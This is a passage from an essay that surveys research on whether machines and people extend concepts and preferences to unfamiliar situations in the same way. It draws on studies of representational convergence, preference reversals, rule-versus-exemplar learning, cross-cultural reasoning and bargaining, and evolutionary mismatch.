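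A similar idea in AI research is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. An apple contains a huge number of molecules, but a few facts about it are enough for most purposes. Wentworth hypothesizes that most human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of mind "converge to approximately the same abstract concepts". If so, a machine would arrive at the concept of an apple without copying it from people, and might well extend it to new cases as people do.

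*Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives conditions under which one learner's concepts are certain to translate into another's. If a bent coin is flipped a thousand times, either half of the flips is enough to estimate how strongly the coin favors heads. This bias also accounts for everything the two halves have in common, so once someone knows it exactly, one half is no further help in predicting the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a hidden variable with both features translates into the concepts of any other learner who predicts the same observations, and that nothing weaker guarantees this.

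The theorem does not solve Goodman's problem, however, because it applies only to learners whose predictions already agree. A person who expects green emeralds in 2031 and one who expects blue ones do not meet that condition.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth writes that if natural abstraction basically works, most human concepts can be translated faithfully into those of a powerful AI system. He sees perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a far more pessimistic researcher, is basically right to disagree. A comment on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that languages, cultures and even academic fields divide up the world differently, although human brains are nearly identical. Machines differ from people much more than people differ from each other, so their concepts may differ more too.

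### Evidence on convergence

Whether machines and people arrive at the same concepts is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it intensively since Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations of the world become more alike, even when one network learned from pictures and the other from text. A representation here is a long list of numbers that a network computes for each item. These numbers place the item on a map like Shepard's, but with thousands of dimensions.

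*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Larger networks have more dimensions, which raise some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and more layers, which give researchers more chances to find a good match by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to remove any real correspondence, recorded how high the scores still went, and counted only the excess. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. For a standard measure that compares the whole map at once, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether items have the same nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

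Capable models therefore increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but they agree much less about how close. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this across all the items together by joining them with the shortest possible set of links. More capable models agreed more on which items were linked, but the agreement weakened as the researchers required the lengths of the links to match too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, conclude that the hypothesis is about the strongest form of agreement, while the evidence for it concerns one of the weakest.

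A lack of agreement on distances matters if Shepard's law is even roughly right. Two learners may agree that a certain mushroom is the nearest neighbor of a poisonous one, but if one learner places it twice as far away as the other does, that learner may eat it while the other throws it out.

Some of the similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that networks with random parameters were more similar to each other than trained ones. A substantial part of the similarity must therefore come from their common design. People do not share that design, so direct comparisons with people are better evidence here.

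Several of these comparisons favor convergence. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that vision models that generalize better also more closely resemble each other and human brain activity. *CogGym* (2026), a large collection of psychological experiments for people and machines, found that larger and more recent models match human responses better. The correlation between a model's size and its fit was 0.81 for text.

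The same studies and others still find a gap between models and people. *CogGym* also compares whole response distributions (Q with P). The difference between models and people was 0.25 on its scale, against 0.07 between two halves of the human sample. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) collected completions for 846 analogies. Two random halves of the human answers had an average similarity of 0.898, while the closest model had a similarity of 0.825 to people. Raters judged many of the answers that only models gave to be better than the human ones, so a model can differ from people and still do the task well. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), groups of people agreed with each other at 0.95 or above on every kind of sentence, while the models' agreement with people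 on sarcasm and Gen Z slang ranged from 0.55 to 0.75 even in the better of two studies.

Model size may also matter less in comparisons with the brain than it appears to. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier study that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), twenty people and five language models rated 766 words from spoken stories on ten qualities, such as movement, time and emotion. The researchers then used the ratings to predict how closely the brain activity of 22 listeners followed that of the storyteller. Both human and model ratings predicted this, and larger models came closer to people. People and models differed most on animacy, emotion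 and socialness, and a response to the steak from the tank would probably depend on these qualities. The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, are old by now, so the gaps may have narrowed.

All of these tests use familiar kinds of words, pictures and stories. These items are like the emeralds that the gemologist examines before 2031, on which "green" and "grue" agree. Close agreement on familiar items is some reason to expect agreement on strange ones, and the only kind of reason anyone can have in advance, but the evidence so far shows partial agreement even on familiar items. Convergence is evidence about whether a machine would share the human response. That response exists because of facts about people, whether or not any machine shares it.

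### Preferences that depend on the question

A disposition to respond depends on how someone puts the question, and psychologists have shown that this dependence can be severe. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. One typical pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average;
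- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet they would rather play in each of six such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined that they owned a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot. This conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice, in which both answers come from the same underlying values, so anyone who prefers the safe bet should also ask more for it. Reversals in the opposite direction were rare, and 83% of the students never made one.

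Carelessness or indifference cannot easily explain such a one-sided pattern. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and these ratings were as high for choices they later reversed as for the others. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. When students in a second experiment named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept, reversals became less common but did not disappear.

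In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then ran the study in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 volunteers, including seven professional dealers, played with their own money. When these players chose the safe bet from a pair of favorable bets, they still put a higher price on the long shot 81% of the time.

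| Experiment | Type of price | Favored the safe bet when choosing | Favored the safe bet when pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Selling | 51% | 12% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Buying | 53% | 39% |
| 14 students, real bets | Selling | 57% | 30% |
| 44 casino players, real bets (favorable ones only) | Selling | 47% | 14% |

For the first experiment, the notation gives two perfectly definite numbers:

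P(safe bet | s, H, choosing) = 0.51

P(safe bet | s, H, naming a selling price) = 0.12

No third number measures what the students preferred independently of how they were asked. A researcher could mix the two conditions and get 0.51w + 0.12(1 − w), where w is the share of questions that ask for a choice. With equal numbers of both, the result is about 0.32. But the researcher's schedule determines w, not the students.

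A single person can also respond consistently under each condition but inconsistently across them. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets three times out of three. He had priced that bet at 400 points all three times, and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he said yes.

There are two ways to read these results. In 1972 Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote of strategies that "do an injustice to his underlying system of values", as if each player had a true preference that the questions distorted. They later included the 1971 article in a book called *The Construction of Preference*, whose title reflects the other reading, that people often work out a preference only when they have to give an answer. Both readings predict reversals, so reversals alone can't show which is right.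 But anyone who believes in an underlying preference has to say which procedure would reveal it, such as long and well-informed reflection, and the student's steady answers to both questions don't show which procedure that is.

Some responses are less fragile. If one bet had offered a 99% chance of $5 and the other a 99% chance of $4, nearly everyone would surely have favored the first however the question was put. Responses therefore differ in how much they depend on the conditions, and anyone can test this by changing the wording, the order or the type of answer and seeing how much the shares change. The shares for the steak from the tank would probably change a lot. "No animal died for this" and "this grew from the muscle of a calf" are both true, and a vegetarian in 1950 might well have eaten the steak after hearing the first and refused it after hearing the second.

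### Transformative experiences

People often cannot say how they would respond to something unfamiliar, but there can still be an answer. The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied cases of this kind. In *Transformative Experience* (Paul 2014), someone has a single chance to become a modern vampire that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All her friends and relatives have already done it and tell her it is wonderful. Paul (2019) argues that she can still find out what it is like only by becoming one. Paul's real-life example is having a child.

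Such an experience can transform a person in two ways. It can teach her something that no description could have taught her, and it can change what she cares about. Tasting durian for the first time usually does only the former. Someone who has never tried this pungent fruit doesn't know whether she will like it, but her tongue and nose make one reaction far more likely than another. In *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), the psychologist Paul Bloom discusses durian, children and vampires, and disagrees with Paul about how far other people's reports should guide a decision to have such an experience. These reports are clearly useful for estimating P(r | s, H, C). A researcher who gives durian to a hundred people can count how many want a second piece, and the count is just as good even though none of them could have predicted their own answer.

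A change in what someone cares about is harder to deal with. Before the bite, she may find the idea of drinking blood disgusting, and a year later she may pity anyone who doesn't drink it. The review of Paul's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Paul's point that a person who doesn't know what an experience is like also doesn't know how it will change her preferences. Paul suggests deciding by whether one wants to discover the new life, whatever it turns out to be like. That may help her choose, but it does not make her earlier and later judgments agree. There is a fact about how people judge before the experience and another about how they judge after it. The question "How would she respond to being a vampire?" does not specify which of these it is about, just as "Which bet did he prefer?" does not specify how he was asked.

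Ignorance and indeterminacy have different causes in these cases and need different remedies. The first vampire would have had no friends to consult, but there was still a fact about how he would react, and he could learn it by waiting. Waiting would not settle how people would respond to a world in which nobody dies of old age. People who grew up in that world, people who entered it at 80 and people whose doctors added a few years at a time would probably come to care about different things. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how people arrive in that world and when they respond.

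## How differently people extend the same experience

People can reach a new situation by the same route, at the same time and with the same information, and still respond to it differently. With s, H and C all fixed, the only remaining variation is the spread of responses within H. Psychologists measure this spread by giving everyone the same lessons and then asking about a case the lessons left out.

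### Identical lessons

In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) taught 108 students to predict how strongly different doses of an unknown substance arouse people. A bar on a screen showed the dose, the student set a second bar to the level of arousal they expected, and a third bar then showed the correct level. Each student did this 200 times, always with doses between 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The students then made predictions for doses from the whole scale, without feedback.

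Thirty-six of the students were trained on a curve in which arousal peaked at a dose of 50 and fell smoothly on both sides. They learned the trained range well and were just as accurate on new doses within it. Outside that range, 29 of them continued the curve downward on both sides, though less steeply than the true curve. Five did so only at low doses. The other two kept giving levels they had already seen on both sides. DeLosh and colleagues point out that nobody could have told these students apart by their answers inside the trained range.

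How much people disagreed also depended on what they had learned. The other students learned either a straight line or a curve that rises and levels off, and all of them continued it in the same direction.

A V-shaped relation divides people more evenly. In *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict how much of one element a fictional Martian organism releases after absorbing a given amount of another. It releases least when it absorbs 100 units, and steadily more on either side of that, but during training people see only absorbed amounts between about 80 and 120. Beyond this range, some people, whom the researchers called rule learners, continue the V. Others, called exemplar learners, give answers close to the one they learned for the nearest training amount, so their predictions there are almost flat.

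Two later publications give the proportions for this task. *Individual Differences in Student Learning* (McDaniel, Wally and colleagues, 2025) gives them for students in the American Midwest, and *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) gives them for adults recruited online.

| Group | Extended a rule | Stayed near the trained values | Did not learn the trained range |
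|---|---|---|---|
| 107 chemistry students | 54 | 28 | 25 |
| 150 psychology students | 57 | 56 | 37 |
| 95 adults online | 28 | 43 | 24 |

The groups are not strictly comparable, because the chemistry students had an upside-down V and up to 60 extra rounds of practice. Still, the most common response among the chemistry students was a minority response among the online adults. About a quarter of every group never learned the lesson, and when Seow and Anderson repeated the experiment online in *Discontinuities in function learning*, 31 of 59 people failed to learn the trained range. Researchers usually leave such people out of the analysis, which is sensible in a study of learning strategies. But if the reference group is simply "people", the answers of those who failed to learn belong in the response distribution.

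Of the 28 online adults who extended a rule, 16 continued the V. The other 12 produced a zigzag that changed direction about every 20 units, as if the V they had seen were one cycle of a repeating pattern. The training data fit the zigzag exactly as well as the V, just as the gemologist's emeralds fit "grue" as well as "green". People don't expect emeralds to turn blue, but about one in six of the online adults who learned the trained range produced the zigzag.

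### What an average describes

A simplified version of the task, with invented numbers, shows what happens when a researcher averages such answers. Suppose the output is always twice the distance between the input and 100, and everyone trains on inputs from 80 to 120, so they see outputs from 0 to 40. The researcher then asks about an input of 150.

Given an input of 150, a rule learner doubles its distance from 100 and answers 100. An exemplar learner remembers the nearest trained case, an input of 120, and answers 40. If the group contains equal numbers of each, the average answer is 70, which neither way of learning produces. Someone who follows the saw would answer 20, because the line falls from 40 to 0 between 120 and 140 and then rises again. With the proportions that Herzog and Goldwater found (16 for the V, 12 for the saw and 43 for the nearest value), the average is about 50, which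 also matches none of the individual answers.

The average can mislead anyone who trains a system on human answers, because predictions are commonly scored by their squared error. If half the group answers 100 and half answers 40, a prediction of 70 is wrong by 30 for everyone, and its average squared error is 900. A prediction of either 100 or 40 is exactly right for half the group and wrong by 60 for the other half, so its average squared error is 1,800. A system that minimizes this error will therefore learn to answer 70, which no human in the group does. Scoring by the size of the error, without squaring it, doesn't solve the problem, since all three predictions are then wrong by 30 on average.

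The response distribution shows how learners differ, which the average hides. Here P(100 | s, H, C) and P(40 | s, H, C) are both 0.5, and P(70 | s, H, C) is zero, even though 70 is the average response. Inside the trained range, both kinds of learner answer 20 for an input of 110, so the average describes everyone. A designer who checks averages only inside that range would not discover that they describe nobody a little outside it.

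### How far the difference lies in the person

There is some evidence that certain people consistently extend rules while others consistently rely on remembered cases, so the spread depends partly on who belongs to H. There is also some evidence that the same person switches between the two from one occasion to the next, which has more to do with the conditions or with chance.

A puzzle about fruit drinks divides people much as the V does. *Individual Difference Factors in the Learning and Transfer of Patterning Discriminations* (Maes, Vanderoost and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which, for example, a pineapple drink and a cherry drink each make people happy, but a mixture of the two makes them sad. With other pairs, each drink makes people sad and the mixture makes them happy. Participants can memorize the effect of every drink, or they can notice that a mixture always has the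 opposite effect from its ingredients. Both methods give the right answers in training. Participants also learn that passion fruit and grape each make people happy, but they learn this only for the separate drinks. The researchers then ask about a mixture of the two. Someone who noticed the rule expects it to make people sad, while someone who goes by the ingredients expects it to make them happy.

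According to Maes and colleagues, about half of the people in earlier studies of this kind generalized by the rule. In their own study, 60 people trained until they got at least 32 of 36 drinks right, and 37 of them followed the rule on more than half of the critical questions. Only eight followed it every time, and four never did. The rest were inconsistent, so in this task "rule learner" describes one end of a range rather than a separate type of person.

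Herzog and Goldwater gave 96 people five tasks to see whether the same people favored rules in all of them. Two were the V and a patterning puzzle about foods and allergies, and the other three used pairs of shapes, nonsense words and pictures. In the nonsense-word task, words ending in "k" were animals and words ending in "t" were plants. If "lonsink" is an animal, a person who found the rule will call "lonsint" a plant, while one who memorized the words will call it an animal because it looks so much like "lonsink".

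People who continued the V also tended to find the rules for the shapes (a correlation of 0.40) and the words (0.32), and to match pictures by the roles things play instead of how they look (0.31). Patterning had almost no relation to the words or the pictures, and Herzog and Goldwater dropped it from their second analysis. Results on the other four tasks suggested a common factor, which they interpret as a general learning strategy. This factor was practically unrelated to working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once (a correlation of 0.03). McDaniel and Cahill's team had found in 2014 that people with more working memory were more likely to use rules. Herzog and Goldwater are confident that strategy and memory are different but less confident that they are entirely unrelated.

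Correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 are high enough to show that people differ in a fairly stable way, but too low to predict what a particular person will do. Among the same 96 people, the share who used a rule also changed with the task, from 25% for the words to 44% for the shapes. So a designer could not measure the share of rule learners once and apply it to every new situation.

It is also unclear whether exemplar learners prefer to work without rules. Partway through the study, Herzog and Goldwater began asking participants what they had tried to do. Of 44 people who answered about the shapes, 39 had looked for a rule but only 22 had found one. Many people who seemed to favor memorizing had turned to it after failing to find a rule. Another minute or a hint, both of which are changes in C, might have let them find it.

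Said and Fischer (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*. They told 511 people how the number of bacteria in a culture changed over eight time points, then asked them to predict the next five. The number fell faster and faster. Judged by the accuracy of their predictions, fewer than 20% had learned this rule. But the participants also had to pick the right graph from a set showing three kinds of curve. For the first culture, 67% of those the usual method would class as exemplar learners picked the right kind, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They apparently knew the shape of the curve but did not use it when they typed in numbers.

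In a second experiment, some people typed numbers and others clicked on a grid to draw the curve. Of those who typed, 17 to 19% seemed to know the rule, compared with 50 to 57% of those who drew. Part of this gap arose because Said and Fischer scored the drawings more leniently. Under the strictest standard they tried, the share among those who drew was 20 to 29%. Even so, "response" needs to be defined carefully, because a person's numbers and drawing can imply different extensions of the same lesson, much as the gamblers in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments chose one bet and put a higher price on the other.

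Forgetting cannot fully explain the spread either. Little, Shiffrin and Laham (2024), in *Function estimation*, gave about 170 Australian psychology students 24 graphs of scattered points and asked them to draw the curve that had produced each set. All the points stayed in view, yet some students drew a smooth line through the general trend and others followed every local bump. The points alone don't show whether a bump is part of the pattern or noise, and the students presumably made different assumptions about this. The curves became smoother when the graphs had more points, as one would expect when data begin to outweigh priors.

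There is some evidence that these differences matter outside the laboratory. McDaniel and colleagues (2025) review earlier studies of chemistry and biology courses, in which rule learners and exemplar learners did equally well on exam questions that resembled problems from class, but exemplar learners did worse on unfamiliar ones. General ability did not account for this. Students seem to have little idea which kind of learner they are. In the 2025 studies, their answers to two questionnaires about how deeply they study had no consistent relation to how they extended the V.

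Other results are less consistent. In *Individual Differences in Function Learning* (Fadler, 2012), students read passages on subjects such as bats and then answered questions, some of which asked them to apply the facts to something new, such as the design of an aircraft. In the first experiment, rule learners did better on every type of question, including those that required only memory, but this advantage did not reappear in the second. It is therefore uncertain whether the way someone extends a curve predicts how they would apply what they learn from a passage.

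### Michigan students, Itza' Maya and tree experts

Nearly all the people in these experiments were university students or adults who do paid tasks online. In 1997 Alejandro López and colleagues compared one such group, students at the University of Michigan, with the Itza' Maya of lowland Guatemala, who depend on local plants and animals for their living. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, describes the study.

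Participants first sorted cards of the mammals in their own area, which showed how similar each group found any two species. They then heard about two new diseases, one affecting a pair of similar species and the other a pair of dissimilar ones, and judged which disease was more likely to affect "all mammals around here".

The students chose the disease of the dissimilar pair 96% of the time. They presumably reasoned that a disease that affects both mice and deer can probably affect most of the animals in between, while a disease of mice and rats may be limited to rodents. The Itza' chose the dissimilar pair only 38% of the time. Some said that such different animals were unlikely to catch the same disease. Others pointed out that two similar species may live in different places and so spread a disease more widely. López and colleagues did not analyze these explanations systematically, but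 the Itza' seem to have chosen the pair whose shared disease they could explain better.

Neither group made a mistake. The students' answer is better if what matters is which bodies a disease can infect, and the answer the Itza' preferred is better if what matters is which animals meet each other. The question didn't specify which mattered, so each group relied on what it knew.

To test whether the difference between Itza' villagers in Guatemala and American students is cultural, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) asked American tree experts the same kind of question about tree diseases. The experts did not choose the dissimilar pair significantly more often than chance. In 56% of their explanations, they mentioned causes and ecology, such as where a species grows, how well it resists disease and whether it is native. In this respect they were more like the Itza' than like the American students.

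Knowledge therefore probably explains more of the gap than culture does, but the comparison is inconclusive because the experts judged trees and the other two groups judged mammals. It also lacks a group of Itza' who know little about the forest, and such people may be hard to find.

Which explanation is right matters a good deal for defining the target. If students answer differently only because they know less, the difference can move from H to C. To test this, a researcher could give them a good account of which animals share a habitat and then ask again. If they still preferred the dissimilar pair, the remaining gap would belong to H, and more information of the same kind would not remove it.

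Experts also change their answers with the question more than novices do. Coley and colleagues told commercial fishermen and students that two sea creatures shared "theta", which they described to some participants as a property and to others as a disease, and asked which other creatures would have it. The students relied on similarity in both cases. The fishermen relied on similarity for the property, but they expected the disease to pass from infected creatures to their predators. The effect of changing one word in C therefore depends on the group, and a researcher who measured it in students could not assume it would be the same in fishermen.

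### Dividing money in fifteen societies

The Itza' and the students disagreed about a matter of fact. People can also disagree about how to behave in a situation that is new to all of them. The best-known comparison of such behavior used a bargaining game.

In the ultimatum game, two anonymous players divide a sum of money in a single round. The proposer offers the responder a share. If the responder accepts, both keep their parts, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. Students in industrial countries instead offer somewhat over 40% on average, and many refuse offers below 20%.

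The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a large group of field researchers took the game to fifteen small-scale societies, among them foragers, herders and farmers. The stakes were usually worth a day's wages or more. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001) reported the results in *In Search of Homo Economicus*. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% in Lamalera, a whaling village in Indonesia. Refusals varied just as much, and not always in step with the offers:

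| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (small camps) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (large camp) | 40% | 5 of 26 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

The Machiguenga and the Hadza in small camps made similarly low offers, but the Machiguenga almost always accepted them, while the Hadza refused more than a quarter. The Au's average offer was about the same as that of the Orma or American students, but the Au refused offers far more often than the Orma did. Some Au and Gnau responders turned down offers of more than half the money, which responders elsewhere hardly ever do.

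Henrich and colleagues attribute this to local customs of giving. Among the Au and Gnau, anyone who accepts a gift, even an unrequested one, must repay it when the giver chooses, so a large offer from a stranger may have looked like a debt. The Aché's generous offers resemble their daily practice of sharing hunters' meat with the whole camp.

The clearest case comes from a different game, in which each player can put money into a common pot. The researcher increases the pot and divides it equally among all the players, regardless of how much each put in. When the Orma heard the rules, they immediately named the game after the *harambee*, a Kenyan custom in which households contribute to a new school or road. They put in 58% of their money on average. The Orma generalized by comparing the new game to a familiar institution and acting as they would have done there, and people with no *harambee*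 would have to compare it to something else.

Average offers seem to reflect the society more than the individual player. A player's age, sex or wealth explained little of the variation within each group. Two features explained about two thirds of the variation between groups: how much people bought and sold in markets, and how much their livelihood depended on working with people outside their family. This result is suggestive at best, because it rests on fewer than twenty groups and on the researchers' own rankings of them.

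Critics also questioned the method. A different researcher ran the games in nearly every place, with somewhat different instructions and in a different language, so some of the variation between societies may come from differences between experimenters. Villagers who have known each other all their lives may not have believed that their choices would stay secret. In Lamalera the responders faced low offers that the experimenter had made up, so their refusals cannot be compared directly with those elsewhere. Several samples were small, such as the 21 Machiguenga pairs. The explanations involving gifts and meat came after the results, when it is easier to find a custom that fits.

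A second round of studies answered some of these objections. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) used a standard procedure with 1,762 adults in fifteen populations, and willingness to refuse a low offer still differed greatly from place to place. The first round's methods may partly explain how large its differences were, but they don't explain why there were differences at all.

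The Hadza results complicate the idea of a cultural standard. The Hadza share a language and a way of life, but people in one large camp offered 40% and people in small camps offered 27%. Asking what a Hadza would offer is therefore no better defined than asking what a human would offer, unless we specify the camp.

### The Moral Machine

The largest comparison across countries is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups of people or animals it would kill. The site collected almost 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories.

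Worldwide, visitors tended to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The researchers grouped countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Taiwan and several Muslim countries) and Southern (mainly Latin America, with France and some places under French influence). The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women.

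The sample is enormous but self-selected. Visitors had internet access and an interest in the subject, and those who gave personal details were mostly young, male and educated. More visitors of the same kind would make the figures more precise without making them more representative of a country. The clusters also describe countries, and two people in the same country can disagree more than two countries do on average. The visitors' choices had no consequences for them, unlike refusing an offer of a day's wages. The survey is good evidence that people in different places answer a question differently when nobody has had to answer it in practice, but weaker evidence about what their answers are.

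### What people share

A collection of experiments about disagreement can exaggerate it. Researchers look for tasks that divide people, and a task on which everyone agrees rarely leads to a publication. There is also good evidence, some of it from the same studies, that people have much in common.

The Itza' and the Michigan students sorted their local mammals in broadly similar ways, and both arrangements matched the one biologists use fairly well. In simpler inferences, both groups expected a disease to spread more readily to similar species than to dissimilar ones, and considered a typical mammal a better guide to the others than an unusual one. They differed only in how much weight they gave to variety in the evidence.

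The two groups also agreed on which level of category is most useful. A person can classify the same living thing as a white oak, an oak, a tree or a plant. In *Does Rank Have Its Privilege?*, Coley, Medin and Atran (1997) tested how confidently people would extend a property from some members of a category to all of them. Both groups were confident about categories at about the level of oak or trout, and much less confident at the level of tree or fish. This surprised psychologists, because earlier research had found that American city dwellers recognize and name things most easily at the level of tree or fish. The students apparently assumed that oaks have more in common with each other than they could have listed. The agreement between two such different groups suggests that this habit of thought does not depend on much experience of nature.

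Experts can fall back on the novices' way of thinking. In another study that Coley and colleagues describe, musicians and people without musical training rated arguments such as "Beethoven and Bach use a certain technique, so Mozart does too." Half of the arguments should seem strong to someone who judges by similarity of style, either because the composers resembled the one in the conclusion or because the conclusion was about all composers and the examples were as varied as Bach and Bob Marley. With plenty of time, the untrained people rated these arguments well above the rest (4.5 against 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7), while the musicians made no reliable distinction. One musician thought that Mozart had something important in common with Bon Jovi, because both use a strong beat. When both groups had to answer quickly, the musicians rated the arguments almost exactly as the untrained people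 did (4.2 against 3.0 for the musicians and 4.0 against 3.0 for the others). Each group had only about a dozen people, but if the result holds, a designer could get closer agreement from people by giving them less time to think, though designers don't usually want hurried judgments.

People show some of the most striking agreement in perception. Little and colleagues mention research that found similar constellations in many cultures, which the researchers attribute to a shared tendency to group nearby points. Stars can be connected in endless ways, yet people who never met picked out some of the same groups, though they didn't agree about what the figures represent.

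The bargaining games also showed some common patterns across societies. People in all fifteen societies departed from what pure selfishness predicts. In the second round of studies, people in every population became more willing to punish an unequal division as it became more unequal, although in some places few people ever punished one.

Agreement of this kind narrows the range of human responses. A system that grouped deer with mushrooms, or that expected a disease of oaks to spare other oaks and strike trout, would be outside that range. But people who agree in this way can still respond differently. The Itza' and the students had similar ideas about how animals are classified and which ones are alike, yet they gave opposite answers about which disease would spread.

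## Evolved human drives in modern environments

Nearly everyone likes sweet food, but many people wish they liked it less. Biologists explain such cases by evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that once helped organisms survive or reproduce stops helping because their environment has changed. If much of human behavior in the modern world is like this, people may be a poor standard for machines that have to cope with unfamiliar situations. Conjecture allowed for this possibility when it declined to claim that human cognition is unusually robust far from familiar conditions.

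### How mismatch arises

Human ancestors who enjoyed sweet food ate more of it, and because energy was often scarce, they tended to leave more descendants. Over many generations the liking spread. People came to like the taste itself rather than its benefit to survival, because the tongue can detect sugar but not a meal's effect on reproduction. Sweetness was a good cue to useful food as long as most sweet things were ripe fruit or honey. Then people learned to refine sugar, and factories made it cheap. Sweetness is now a poor guide to what a person needs to eat, but people like it as much as ever. They even buy artificially sweetened drinks, which taste of sugar but contain almost no energy.

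For most of human history, people who wanted sex generally had children whether they planned to or not, so the desire for sex spread without people also wanting as many descendants as possible. Reliable contraception now lets people have sex without having children, and many couples who could afford to raise ten children have two or none.

An exaggerated cue can produce a stronger response than the real thing. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied such cues, now known as supernormal stimuli, in the mid-twentieth century. A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at the red spot on its parent's bill. Tinbergen's team found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers, a type of shorebird, tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own.

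Nearly every bill that gull chicks had ever encountered fit both the rule "peck at your parent's bill" and the rule "peck at something thin and red with sharp contrasts", much as the vegetarian's refusals in 1950 fit two rules about meat. The rod fit only the rule about appearance, and the chicks followed that rule.

### Three meanings of "erratic"

Someone who calls human behavior in modern conditions erratic may mean any of three things:

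- it fails by the measure of genetic fitness;
- people themselves regret it;
- nobody could have predicted it.

Contraception clearly fails in terms of fitness, but most people who use it are glad to have it. Fitness measures how well genes spread, which AI designers have no wish to promote. A designer who rejected every human response that lowers fitness would also have to reject adopting a stranger's child.

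Regret is a better reason for concern. Someone who regrets finishing a packet of biscuits has done something they don't endorse, and a system that copied people's eating would copy the fault. This affects whether the target is worth matching, but not whether it is well defined, because a response that people regret is as definite as any other. Similarly, someone who forgets to carry when adding gets wrong but definite answers.

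Only unpredictability could make the target ill-defined. If nobody can predict how a drive will respond to a new cue, a designer can't specify in advance what a matching system should do. This is less serious if the response is merely unknown, like a person's first reaction to durian, than if it varies so much with the conditions that no general description of the situation could predict it. Food is a good source of evidence because researchers can change what people eat and weigh what they leave.

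### Trials of ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made mostly of cheap extracts of other foods, plus additives. Examples include sweets, many breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, tested how such food affects the amount people eat. Ten men and ten women lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers served about twice the energy each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. As served, the two menus contained similar amounts of energy, protein, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, salt and fiber.

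The twenty participants ate an average of 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the other, an increase of about a fifth. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on that diet and lost 0.9 kg in two weeks on the other. But the difference in intake nearly disappeared on the one day each week they spent in a small chamber that measured how much energy they burned. On those days they ate 2,651 kilocalories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 on the other. The chamber days had their own menus, so either the food or the setting may explain this.

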